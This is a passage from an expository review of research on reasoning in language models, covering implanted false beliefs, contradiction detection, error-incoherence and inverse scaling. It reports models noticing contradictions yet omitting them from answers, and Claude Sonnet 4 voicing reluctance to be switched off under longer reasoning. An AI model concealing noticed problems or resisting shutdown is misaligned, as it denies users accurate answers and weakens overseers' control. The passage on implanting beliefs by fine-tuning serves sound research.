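Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of a belief in three ways. They checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether the belief persisted when they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the claim, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. They also checked whether linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones classified the claim as true.

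In Llama 3.3 70B, the implanted beliefs did well on all three, except for the absurd ones. Asserting a claim in the system prompt also got the model to use it, but the model often gave it up when challenged. The fine-tuned models argued back, citing details from the invented world. The researchers also trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to pick out implanted falsehoods. It still detected most of them, though not the most plausible. The researchers point out that a difference in internal activity doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim.

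The model's beliefs about gravity were clearly fragmented. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems without correcting it, even though it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

### More thinking about a false belief

To find out whether longer reasoning would expose the false beliefs, Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from 2025. Two were absurd, two were technical errors and two concerned earlier events. The researchers lengthened the model's thinking in four ways:

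- They asked it to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps.
- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They asked it to think aloud for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced it to use an exact number of reasoning tokens, by cutting off longer chains of thought and preventing the model from ending shorter ones.

In every case, the researchers also prompted the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted anything else the model knew. None of the four methods consistently weakened the false beliefs. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that.

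The model sometimes identified the conflict but settled on the false belief. In one chain of thought about cakes, Qwen mentioned that 350°F is common advice, compared the two temperatures and settled on 450°F. The model rarely changed position partway through its reasoning (in 10 per cent of cases or fewer). When it did, it usually moved from the false belief to the true one if the false claim was absurd, and from the true belief to the false one if the false claim was more plausible, so reasoning tended to move it towards the more plausible side.

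Poor recall can't be the whole explanation. In another version of the test, the model had full descriptions of both the true world and the false one in its prompt and had to pick which was more likely to be real. More thinking still made little difference.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training doesn't reward models for criticising their deeply held beliefs. This is plausible, since mathematics problems seldom require a model to reject a belief it already holds. They add that the skill may be of so little use in most tasks that future training won't encourage it either. They haven't tested this hypothesis. One test would be to train a model on problems it can solve only by giving up a belief, then see whether it also starts to question unrelated beliefs.

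The scoring may hide some of the model's doubt. A judge model decided whether each answer agreed with the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded unclear answers. Suppose that with little thinking, 90 answers in 100 are false, five are true and five are unclear. The measured belief is 90/95, or about 95 per cent. If more thinking left 57 false, three true and 40 unclear, the measured belief would be 57/60, also 95 per cent, even though the model was unsure much more often. The chains of thought Slocum and colleagues describe don't suggest a change this large, but the score alone can't rule it out.

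### Whether implanted beliefs resemble ordinary ones

The training text may also have made these beliefs unusually hard to dislodge. All 40,000 documents agree with one another, and the invented world they describe includes reasons for the claim and answers to likely objections. When the model looks for a contradiction, it may instead find an explanation from the documents. A model that picks up a false belief from the web has usually also seen some text that disputes it, so reasoning might correct that belief more easily.

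Some of the researchers' other experiments bear on this objection. Belief typically emerged with 2,000 to 10,000 documents rather than the full 40,000, and labelling every document as false weakened only the absurd claims. However, more varied documents made the models much better at applying a claim to indirectly related questions, which suggests that broad support does matter. None of these experiments varied how much the documents agreed with each other. Including some documents that gave the true temperature could show how much disagreement it takes before longer reasoning starts to help.

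The objection is also limited because the original training data already contained disagreement. That data presumably included many recipes that call for 350°F, and Qwen mentioned that advice before rejecting it.

### Confident first answers

Beliefs from ordinary training avoid this problem, though it is harder to know which of them a model holds firmly. In June 2025, Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated this from the probabilities that a model gave to each option in a multiple-choice question before reasoning. If there are $n$ options with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the normalised entropy is

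$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i .$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one option and 1 when it considers all options equally likely. With four options, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.12, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. Wan and colleagues treated low entropy as a sign of a strong belief. Their method shows how the strength of a belief affects the reasoning, unlike the Martingale Score, which measures how reasoning moves a belief.

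The main example was Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. When the model had a strong belief, its chains of thought tended to be shorter. More of their length went to explaining one answer, they contained fewer reasons for rejecting the others, and they more often included a firm conclusion. Four stronger models read each chain of thought and voted on which answer it supported. Their vote matched Mistral's first answer more often when its belief was strong. If Mistral was confidently wrong at first, it usually stayed wrong. Most of these errors came from the chain of thought, which supported the wrong answer.

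Strong beliefs and short chains of thought would go together to some extent even without any bias, because easy questions produce confident answers and need little reasoning. Keeping a confident answer is also sensible if confident answers are usually right, so only the confidently wrong cases count against the model. Wan and colleagues calculated the correlations from averages over groups of questions, which makes a relationship look stronger than it is for individual questions.

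One comparison suggests that the missing ingredient is often a fact the model hasn't brought up. StrategyQA contains yes/no questions that depend on unstated facts, and the researchers tested the models with and without those facts in the prompt. A chain of thought raised accuracy by this many percentage points:

| Model | Facts left out | Facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 | 7.4 |
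| Llama3-8B | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 3.5 | 2.6 |

For two of the three models, reasoning helped about twice as much when the model didn't have to recall the facts itself. All three models are small and weren't trained for long reasoning, so the study can't show whether that training makes a model more likely to argue against its first answer.

### Beliefs with support from related facts

The strength of a belief also depends on what else the model knows about the subject. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) showed that a model can give the same answer every time and still abandon it easily. Qwen3-30B consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other agents in the conversation agreed on him. Across 995 questions that the model had answered correctly 30 times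 out of 30, interference like this cut accuracy to 33.8 per cent.

To predict which answers would survive, the researchers asked about related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. Each question had about eight of these neighbours. Let $p^*$ be the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and $p_i$ the share for neighbour $i$. The score is

$$S=p^*\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i\right)^{1/m}.$$

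Suppose a model always gets the main question right. If it answers each of three neighbouring questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, its score is 0.9. If its accuracy on one of them falls to 10 per cent, the score drops to 0.43. The score measures whether the neighbouring answers are correct, so a perfectly consistent set of false beliefs would still score badly.

Xu and colleagues then compared the 35 per cent of facts with the lowest scores (isolated) and the 35 per cent with the highest (supported). They had other agents assert a wrong answer or talk about it. Accuracy, which had been at or near 100 per cent, fell by these percentages, with isolated facts first and supported facts second:

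| Model | Immediate answer | Chain of thought | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7 / 16.0 | 31.6 / 20.4 | 23.0 / 15.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8 / 17.6 | 27.7 / 19.1 | 16.0 / 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 / 18.7 | 33.0 / 23.6 | 17.9 / 12.4 |

Supported facts held up better than isolated ones in every case. Prompting for a chain of thought made most of the losses worse, while a second message asking the model to reconsider its answer reduced all of them. This message also helped the thinking version of Qwen3, which already reasons before answering. Its loss on isolated facts shrank from 22.6 to 15.4 per cent.

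However, the models knew the right answer to nearly all of these questions beforehand, so reconsidering could help by returning them to what they already believed. The experiment doesn't show that the same request would overturn a firm false belief, and support from related beliefs could make such a belief harder to overturn. The documents that Slocum and colleagues wrote surrounded each false claim with related false claims, which may be why the implanted beliefs survived so much scrutiny.

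### Contradictions in the question itself

A model should find a conflict more easily when both sides of it are in the prompt, since it doesn't have to recall either one. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested 15 models in May 2025 on 1,200 mathematics problems with planted errors. Half of the problems contained a contradiction, either between two stated facts or between a stated fact and something that follows from the others. The rest contained a mistake in a partly or fully worked solution. The researchers counted how often a model's answer reported the error, first without any hint and then with an instruction to check the problem for errors:

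| Model | No hint | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 24.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 35.3% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

Reasoning models were not clearly better or worse than other models at reporting errors. When not told to look for errors, the three Qwen3 models reported them 6 to 11 percentage points more often with thinking turned on, but R1 reported half as many as V3. When the models were told to look, these differences nearly disappeared. Even o4-mini, which almost never mentioned an error on its own, then found about three-quarters of them.

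Models most easily caught direct contradictions between stated facts. Contradictions that required some inference were harder to catch, as they were for Lewis. All the models the researchers compared by difficulty did worse on harder mathematics. The measures don't count false alarms on sound problems, so the rates for models told to check may make those models look better than they are.

Later tests had similar results. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), ordinary open-weight models almost always missed inconsistencies in the premises and kept reasoning. Models trained for reasoning noticed them more often, but still far from reliably, and their success depended on where the contradiction appeared.

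More recent models missed contradictions in tax cases too. Sadowski and Chudziak's *Solving versus Verifying* (September 2026) added a conflicting statement about marital status, filing status or dependants to cases that the models could otherwise solve. One case described a couple as filing jointly in one sentence and separately in another. The models had to return the tax due, or null if the facts didn't determine it.

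Four reasoning models (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) had solved roughly 90 per cent or more of the original cases. When the facts contained a contradiction, the models returned null at most 15 per cent of the time and gave the original answer in 63 to 76 per cent of cases. The same models flagged 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions when asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent, so they were able to detect most conflicts but usually didn't use that ability when solving the problem.

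The same models usually returned null when a necessary number was missing. A model cannot finish the calculation without an income, but when given two filing statuses it can finish by ignoring one of them.

### After the model notices

Some models identify a contradiction while reasoning but leave it out of the answer. In one of the problems that Li and colleagues used, Mariah knits with a quarter of a skein of yarn, a skein is 364 yards long, and Mariah uses 182 yards. A quarter of a skein would be 91 yards, so the figures conflict. R1's reasoning went over the figures several times and noted the contradiction, then dismissed the fraction as a distraction. Its answer gave a total based on 182 yards and didn't mention the conflict.

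So the low rates without a hint partly measure what models report rather than what they notice. Response lengths also suggest that the models noticed errors they didn't report. On the easier problems, R1's average response grew from 956 to 2,590 tokens when the problem contained an error, and o3-mini's grew from 328 to 1,279. Models may differ in whether they hide a conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), Claude flagged conflicts more often to the user than in its reasoning, while Gemini flagged them more often in its reasoning. In the tax study, the researchers saw only the final number, so some of those models may also have noticed the contradiction and picked a side.

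Questions with missing information show most clearly the gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. They test the same willingness to stop and object, although a missing fact isn't an inconsistency. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (April 2025), Fan, Li and colleagues removed a necessary number from grade-school word problems. In 95.5 per cent of its chains of thought, R1 expressed doubt that the problem could be solved, on average by the second step, but it declined to answer or asked for the number only 16.5 per cent of the time. Its responses averaged 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 for the complete problems, and much of the extra text was repetitive.

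GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, objected to 46.9 per cent of the same problems in about 200 tokens. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did slightly better, at 55.7 per cent, which means long reasoning doesn't always have this effect. The rate of doubt is hard to interpret without also knowing how often R1 doubts solvable problems.

Fan and colleagues blame training that rewards correct answers and does little to discourage long reasoning. When they fine-tuned an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, its responses grew longer and it objected to problems less often. This fits Slocum and colleagues' hypothesis, because a model whose training problems all have answers is never rewarded for concluding that a problem has none.

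Sadowski and Chudziak addressed the problem in the tax cases by running the consistency check as a separate call and replacing the model's answer with null whenever the check reported a contradiction. All six models in the study then withheld an answer in 70 to 83 per cent of the contradictory cases, and accuracy on sound cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. But the check covers only the facts in the prompt. It wouldn't catch a false belief about baking temperatures, because a cake recipe gives the model nothing to compare that belief with.

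## Whether longer reasoning steadies answers or scatters them

A model that resolves a conflict between two beliefs on the merits should resolve it the same way every time, since the facts don't change from one conversation to the next. Longer reasoning might therefore make a model's repeated answers agree more often. It might also make them agree less often, because a longer chain of thought has more points where random variation can change the model's direction.

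### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by asking a model each question at least 30 times and splitting its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how far the individual answers scatter around that average. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time has bias but no variance. If it sometimes names Melbourne or Perth instead, some of its error is variance.

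For a multiple-choice question, let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others. Let $f$ be the same kind of list for the option the model picks in one attempt, and $\bar f$ the average of $f$ over all attempts. Then

$$\underbrace{E\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{E\,\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

This is the Brier score again, summed over the options. Hägele and colleagues mostly report a version based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but they found the same pattern with both.

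If a model picks the right one of two options with probability $p$, the error is $2(1-p)$, the squared bias is $2(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $2p(1-p)$. The variance is also the probability that two separate attempts disagree, so it measures how consistently a model's conclusions hold from one conversation to another.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, totalled over a set of questions:

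$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its average answers are right and all of the error is scatter. Because it is a ratio, it can rise while a model becomes steadier:

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| After | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |

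Here the chance that two attempts disagree falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but error-incoherence doubles because bias falls faster than variance.

### Attempts that run long and budgets that grow

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were recent models at the time. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair. They also asked the models safety questions, such as how they would feel about being disconnected, and trained small models to imitate an optimisation algorithm.

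On all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. But the models mostly reasoned longer on harder questions, so this comparison can't show that length itself matters.

To remove the effect of difficulty, the researchers split each model's attempts at the same GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. The same was true on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions. Since similar accuracy implies a roughly similar total error, the higher ratio means more scatter here, unlike in the table above.

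Raising the thinking budget improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If total error fell along with this ratio, variance must have fallen too. Variance may also have fallen for Sonnet 4, since its ratio could stay level or rise even as its answers became steadier.

The two results don't contradict each other. Nobody decided which attempts would run long, so the comparison with the median shows only that length and scatter go together. Raising the budget is an intervention. If longer reasoning scattered answers by itself, a larger budget should have scattered them as well, and for most of these models it slightly reduced the scatter. (An experimenter controls only the budget a model receives, not the tokens it uses, so even this is an imperfect test of length.)

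A third factor may cause both longer reasoning and less consistent answers. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites a hypothesis from earlier work that short solutions come from a good start, while long ones come from a model struggling to recover from a flawed start. That could explain why longer answers are often less accurate, but Hägele and colleagues found little difference in accuracy.

Uncertainty fits their result better. Suppose a model sometimes follows its first impression and sometimes hesitates, and its first impression is usually right on one question and usually wrong on another. Each question has two options:

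| | First question right | Second question right | Overall accuracy | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter attempts | 90% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Longer attempts | 70% | 30% | 50% | 42% |

In the longer attempts, the model avoids its usual mistake on the second question more often, and departs from the right answer to the first just as often. This scatter can be useful, because a model has to depart from its usual answer to correct a consistent mistake. It would also be evidence against the view that models use extra reasoning only to defend their first impression.

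The questions could also be the cause. There may be a plausible short argument for only one or two of the options, but a long enough argument can support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers, whichever model was reasoning.

Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger reasoning budgets help because they leave room for backtracking and correction. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3 by measuring how often it wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its reasoning, but neither of their results shows that corrections made the answers steadier. On GPQA, the frequency of "Wait" had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, error-incoherence was higher when "Wait" was more frequent, which might mean that the models were rechecking their reasoning too much.

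### Forcing a model to continue

A thinking budget usually lets a model stop reasoning before the budget runs out. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead made models continue by replacing the end of their reasoning with "Wait". They did this repeatedly on mathematics problems, using three small models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1.

On grade-school problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2 per cent with 385 tokens of reasoning to 87.3 per cent with about 1,100, then fell to 70.3 per cent with about 16,000. The entropy of its answers, which measures how widely they spread, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 by about 6,100 tokens.

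Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain is an illusion that comes from greater variance. In their illustration, the model's answers follow a bell curve, and so does the reward, which peaks at the best answer. Let $d$ be the distance between the centres of the two curves and $s^2$ the sum of their variances. The expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/(2s^2)},$$

which is highest when $s=d$. The reward curve has a fixed width, so $s$ grows only when the model's answers scatter more.

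If a model's average answer is far from the best one, scattering its answers more widely helps at first, because some of them fall closer to the best answer. With too much scatter, too many of them fall elsewhere. If the average answer is already right, any added scatter makes the answers less accurate.

This explanation works better for tasks where a near miss may earn credit than for mathematics problems, where only the exact answer counts. Random scatter would rarely produce that answer, so it probably can't account for a gain of five percentage points. Some of the extra reasoning presumably corrected mistakes.

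The entropy figures also seem to measure more than disagreement about the answer, probably including differences in how the model words its final response. On a harder set of problems, entropy reached 3.0 while the smallest model still got 78.3 per cent right. To produce that much entropy, the wrong answers would have to be spread over more than a thousand different values per problem.

Even so, accuracy clearly fell after the intervention. A larger budget and a forced "Wait" seem to have opposite effects because the budget gives a model room to finish, while the inserted word makes it reconsider an answer it was about to give. Ghosal and colleagues tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a larger model might instead repeat its answer and stop again.

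### Good first beliefs that reasoning replaces

Long reasoning can also make a model consistently worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit this effect and tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1. They compared reasoning lengths in two ways. In some runs they requested a reasoning budget, with instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". In others they let the model decide how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length.

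In the simplest task, the prompt mentioned two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits there were. The researchers inserted irrelevant probabilities or computer code between the objects and the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without reasoning, but with irrelevant probabilities its accuracy fell to 85–90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. In its chains of thought, the model often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details.

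When the prompt contained five irrelevant statements, R1's shortest answers were about 70 per cent accurate and its longest about 30 per cent. The drop didn't appear when the researchers varied R1's reasoning budget instead. As with error-incoherence, the problem was correlated with the model's own variation in length, but requesting more length didn't cause it.

Another version made trivial questions look like famous puzzles. One gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and began an elaborate calculation, though the answer was one. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, accuracy tended to improve as they added distracting statements, most of all for o3, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. The framing led these models to use their reasoning to solve a familiar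 problem instead of the one asked.

The researchers also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours correlated with the real grades at 0.73, far more strongly than sleep or stress did. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. As its reasoning budget grew, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep, stress and physical activity, and its predictions became less accurate. A model can argue plausibly that tiredness harms exam results, whether or not these data show that effect.

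Opus replaced a sensible, well-supported first belief with others that were easier to argue for. This fits neither the hopeful view, in which reasoning corrects a mistake, nor the rationalization view, in which it defends the first belief. The shift ran in the same direction across many students, so it is a bias and might not appear as scatter. When the prompt included 16 students with their real grades, the model kept relying on study hours at every reasoning budget. Reasoning seems safer when the context contains evidence to check an argument against.

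The effect varied between models. In the runs with requested budgets and no example grades, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, Qwen3-32B improved, and the results for o3 and Sonnet 4 were too noisy to show a trend. Models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic tests however long they reasoned.

Logic puzzles come closest to reconciling beliefs, because a solver has to find one arrangement that satisfies every clue. When the models chose how long to reason, their longer attempts were less accurate. They worked through the clues in order in their shortest attempts, but in the longest they tested one hypothesis after another and rechecked sound deductions, particularly when trying to resolve a contradiction. Results were mixed when the models were asked to reason for a given length, so a hard contradiction may have caused both the longer reasoning and the wrong answers.

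Gema and colleagues also asked the kind of safety question that Hägele and colleagues later used. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether it minded being switched off, its share of compliant answers fell from 60 to 47 per cent as its reasoning grew longer, while o3's share rose slightly, from 72 to 76 per cent. Without reasoning, Sonnet tended to deny that it minded, but with a budget of 16,384 tokens it often described a reluctance to stop. The test does not show which of these conflicting self-descriptions better reflects how the model would act.

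### Disputes over what the measure shows

Critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* objected mainly to its use of the word "incoherence". In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its error would be variance, so it would count as highly incoherent even though it rarely failed. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

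Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, accepted the point about the broken model. He replied that the measure describes what a model's errors look like, not how often it makes them. He also agreed that the accompanying blog post was sloppy, and revised it. Another reply from the study's side suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The abstract for *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference website uses "incoherence", while the revised study uses "error-incoherence".

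RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein still disagree about model size. RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models are at least as coherent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein considers that relationship mixed, but calls the link between longer tasks and error incoherence extremely robust. The evidence for that link is stronger than the evidence about model size, though the study doesn't show that length causes the incoherence.

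The measure has a more basic limitation for studying conflicting beliefs, because it only compares attempts at the same question. Suppose a model always answers yes when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, and also always answers yes when asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine. Its answers to each question never vary, so all of the error is bias and error-incoherence is zero, even though the model contradicts itself.

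Variance on GPQA and MMLU does incidentally capture a little of the effect of framing. Hägele and colleagues placed sample questions before the real one, using ten different sets of samples and three attempts with each, so the variance includes any effect of the samples as well as chance. Separating the two, as Smolin and Wilder did with chains of thought, would show how much of the variance came from changing the samples, which shouldn't affect the answer.

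*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, October 2026) raises a different objection, that a perfectly coherent model can give varying answers if a question has several reasonable readings or if the model has no preference between the options. The paper also reports cases in which error-incoherence is counterintuitive. The formula for two options easily produces such a case. A model that is right nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 90 per cent, while one that is wrong nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 10 per cent, even though the two are equally steady.

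Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had a clear answer, to exclude indifference and ambiguity. They asked a model each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the responses into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They calculated the entropy $H$ of the positions' shares of the responses, then $e^H$, the number of equally common positions that would give the same entropy. By this measure, recent Claude and OpenAI models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. They took the same position in all 20 responses on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. The researchers also asked 20 factual questions neutrally, with a promised reward and with a threat of punishment, and the leading models did very well.

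Versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, did much worse. The insecure-code version produced five incompatible accounts of its identity. Adding reasoning to the training examples of three of these models lowered their entropy by 0.16 to 0.33, but it stayed well above that of the ordinary models.

These results suggest that part of the scatter in other studies comes from the questions. Graham and colleagues don't claim to have shown that leading models are coherent, because they designed the test to catch only glaring incoherence. They also didn't vary how long a model reasoned, so the test can't show whether reasoning made the answers steady.

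### Distractors, recall and newer models

Irrelevant material still lowers accuracy in more realistic tasks. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unrelated documents, old chat logs or misleading passages to questions from 11 existing tests. Misleading passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. Accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer when distractors were present, and the models' answers became more uncertain as the researchers added more distractors. However, these were 2025 models, and a more confusing prompt could cause both long reasoning and wrong answers.

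Their training experiments suggest that models may get distracted partly because training rarely rewards them for judging what is relevant. On questions with unrelated documents, a small Qwen3 model scored 35.7 before extra training, 38.1 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and 55.5 when training also rewarded it for identifying the useful information in its chain of thought. The added reward helped much less with misleading passages, where the model scored 33.4 with it and 31.5 without it.

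Letting a model reason at all can also change how often it declines to answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), thinking roughly doubled GPT-5's accuracy on a set of short factual questions, from 20.1 to 41.4 per cent, and cut its false answers from 24.5 to 14.9 per cent. Thinking also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy, from 12.6 to 22.4 per cent, but increased its false answers from 29.1 to 48.1 per cent. Gemini apparently declined to answer much less often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also declined less often when its contradictions rose at 64,000 tokens.

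*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) gives the clearest comparison across effort levels for models released around the start of 2026. Deictic words, such as "here" and "this", are words whose meaning depends on the situation. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 out of 1 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest effort. Three increases in effort lowered a model's score: Claude Opus 4.6 from high to maximum, Gemini 3 Pro from low to high, and Gemini 3 Flash from medium to high.

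At least two of these declines were very small, since the scores of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro varied by less than 0.025 across all effort levels. Opus had also helped write the test material. The newer models can still lose a little accuracy when they think for longer, but none of these declines resembles the collapse that Ghosal and colleagues produced in small models. The test also measures only accuracy. A model could keep the same score while giving different wrong answers each time, and detecting this would require repeated attempts at each question.

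### Averaging over many attempts

If a model's answers vary by chance, combining several answers to the same question should give a more consistent result. Hägele and colleagues tested this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 32 and measured how much the averages varied.

Suppose each attempt has variance $V$, and the attempts are independent. The sum of $E$ attempts has variance $EV$. Dividing the sum by $E$ to get the average divides its variance by $E^2$, so

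$$\text{variance of the average}=\frac{EV}{E^2}=\frac{V}{E}.$$

The variance falls in proportion to the number of attempts because their chance errors partly cancel. Bias pushes every attempt the same way, so it doesn't cancel. The measurements followed this rule closely. For a model with a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.05, averaging would have this effect:

| Attempts averaged | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
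|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 17% |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 4% |

Voting works in a similar way when the answers can't be averaged. Ghosal and colleagues gave their smallest model about 16,000 tokens for each grade-school problem. Its accuracy fell by 11.8 per cent when they used the tokens on one chain of thought, extended with "Wait", but rose by 10.1 per cent when they divided them among many separate chains and took the most common answer.

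Neither method removes a conflict between framings, because a framing biases every attempt that uses it in the same way. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 30 per cent on average under one framing and 45 per cent under another, and single answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between one answer to each framing has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a single pair of answers could easily hide the 15-point gap. Averaging 25 attempts for each framing reduces that standard deviation to less than three points, which makes the gap clear.

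Voting can even make a contradiction more frequent. Consider a model that says yes 80 per cent of the time to each of two reversed questions. One answer to each question produces a contradiction (two yeses or two noes) with probability

$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68 .$$

If the model answers each question 15 times and the majority decides, each verdict is yes more than 99 per cent of the time, and the two verdicts contradict each other in about 99 per cent of cases.

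An experimenter could average the answers to both wordings and report a single risk of 37.5 per cent, but the model would still answer 30 or 45 per cent, depending on the wording, the next time someone asked. Averaging also ignores which wording led to the better estimate. If Lewis had averaged his old belief that the street ran east-west with his later belief that it ran northeast-southwest, he would have settled on a direction halfway between them, which nothing he knew supported.
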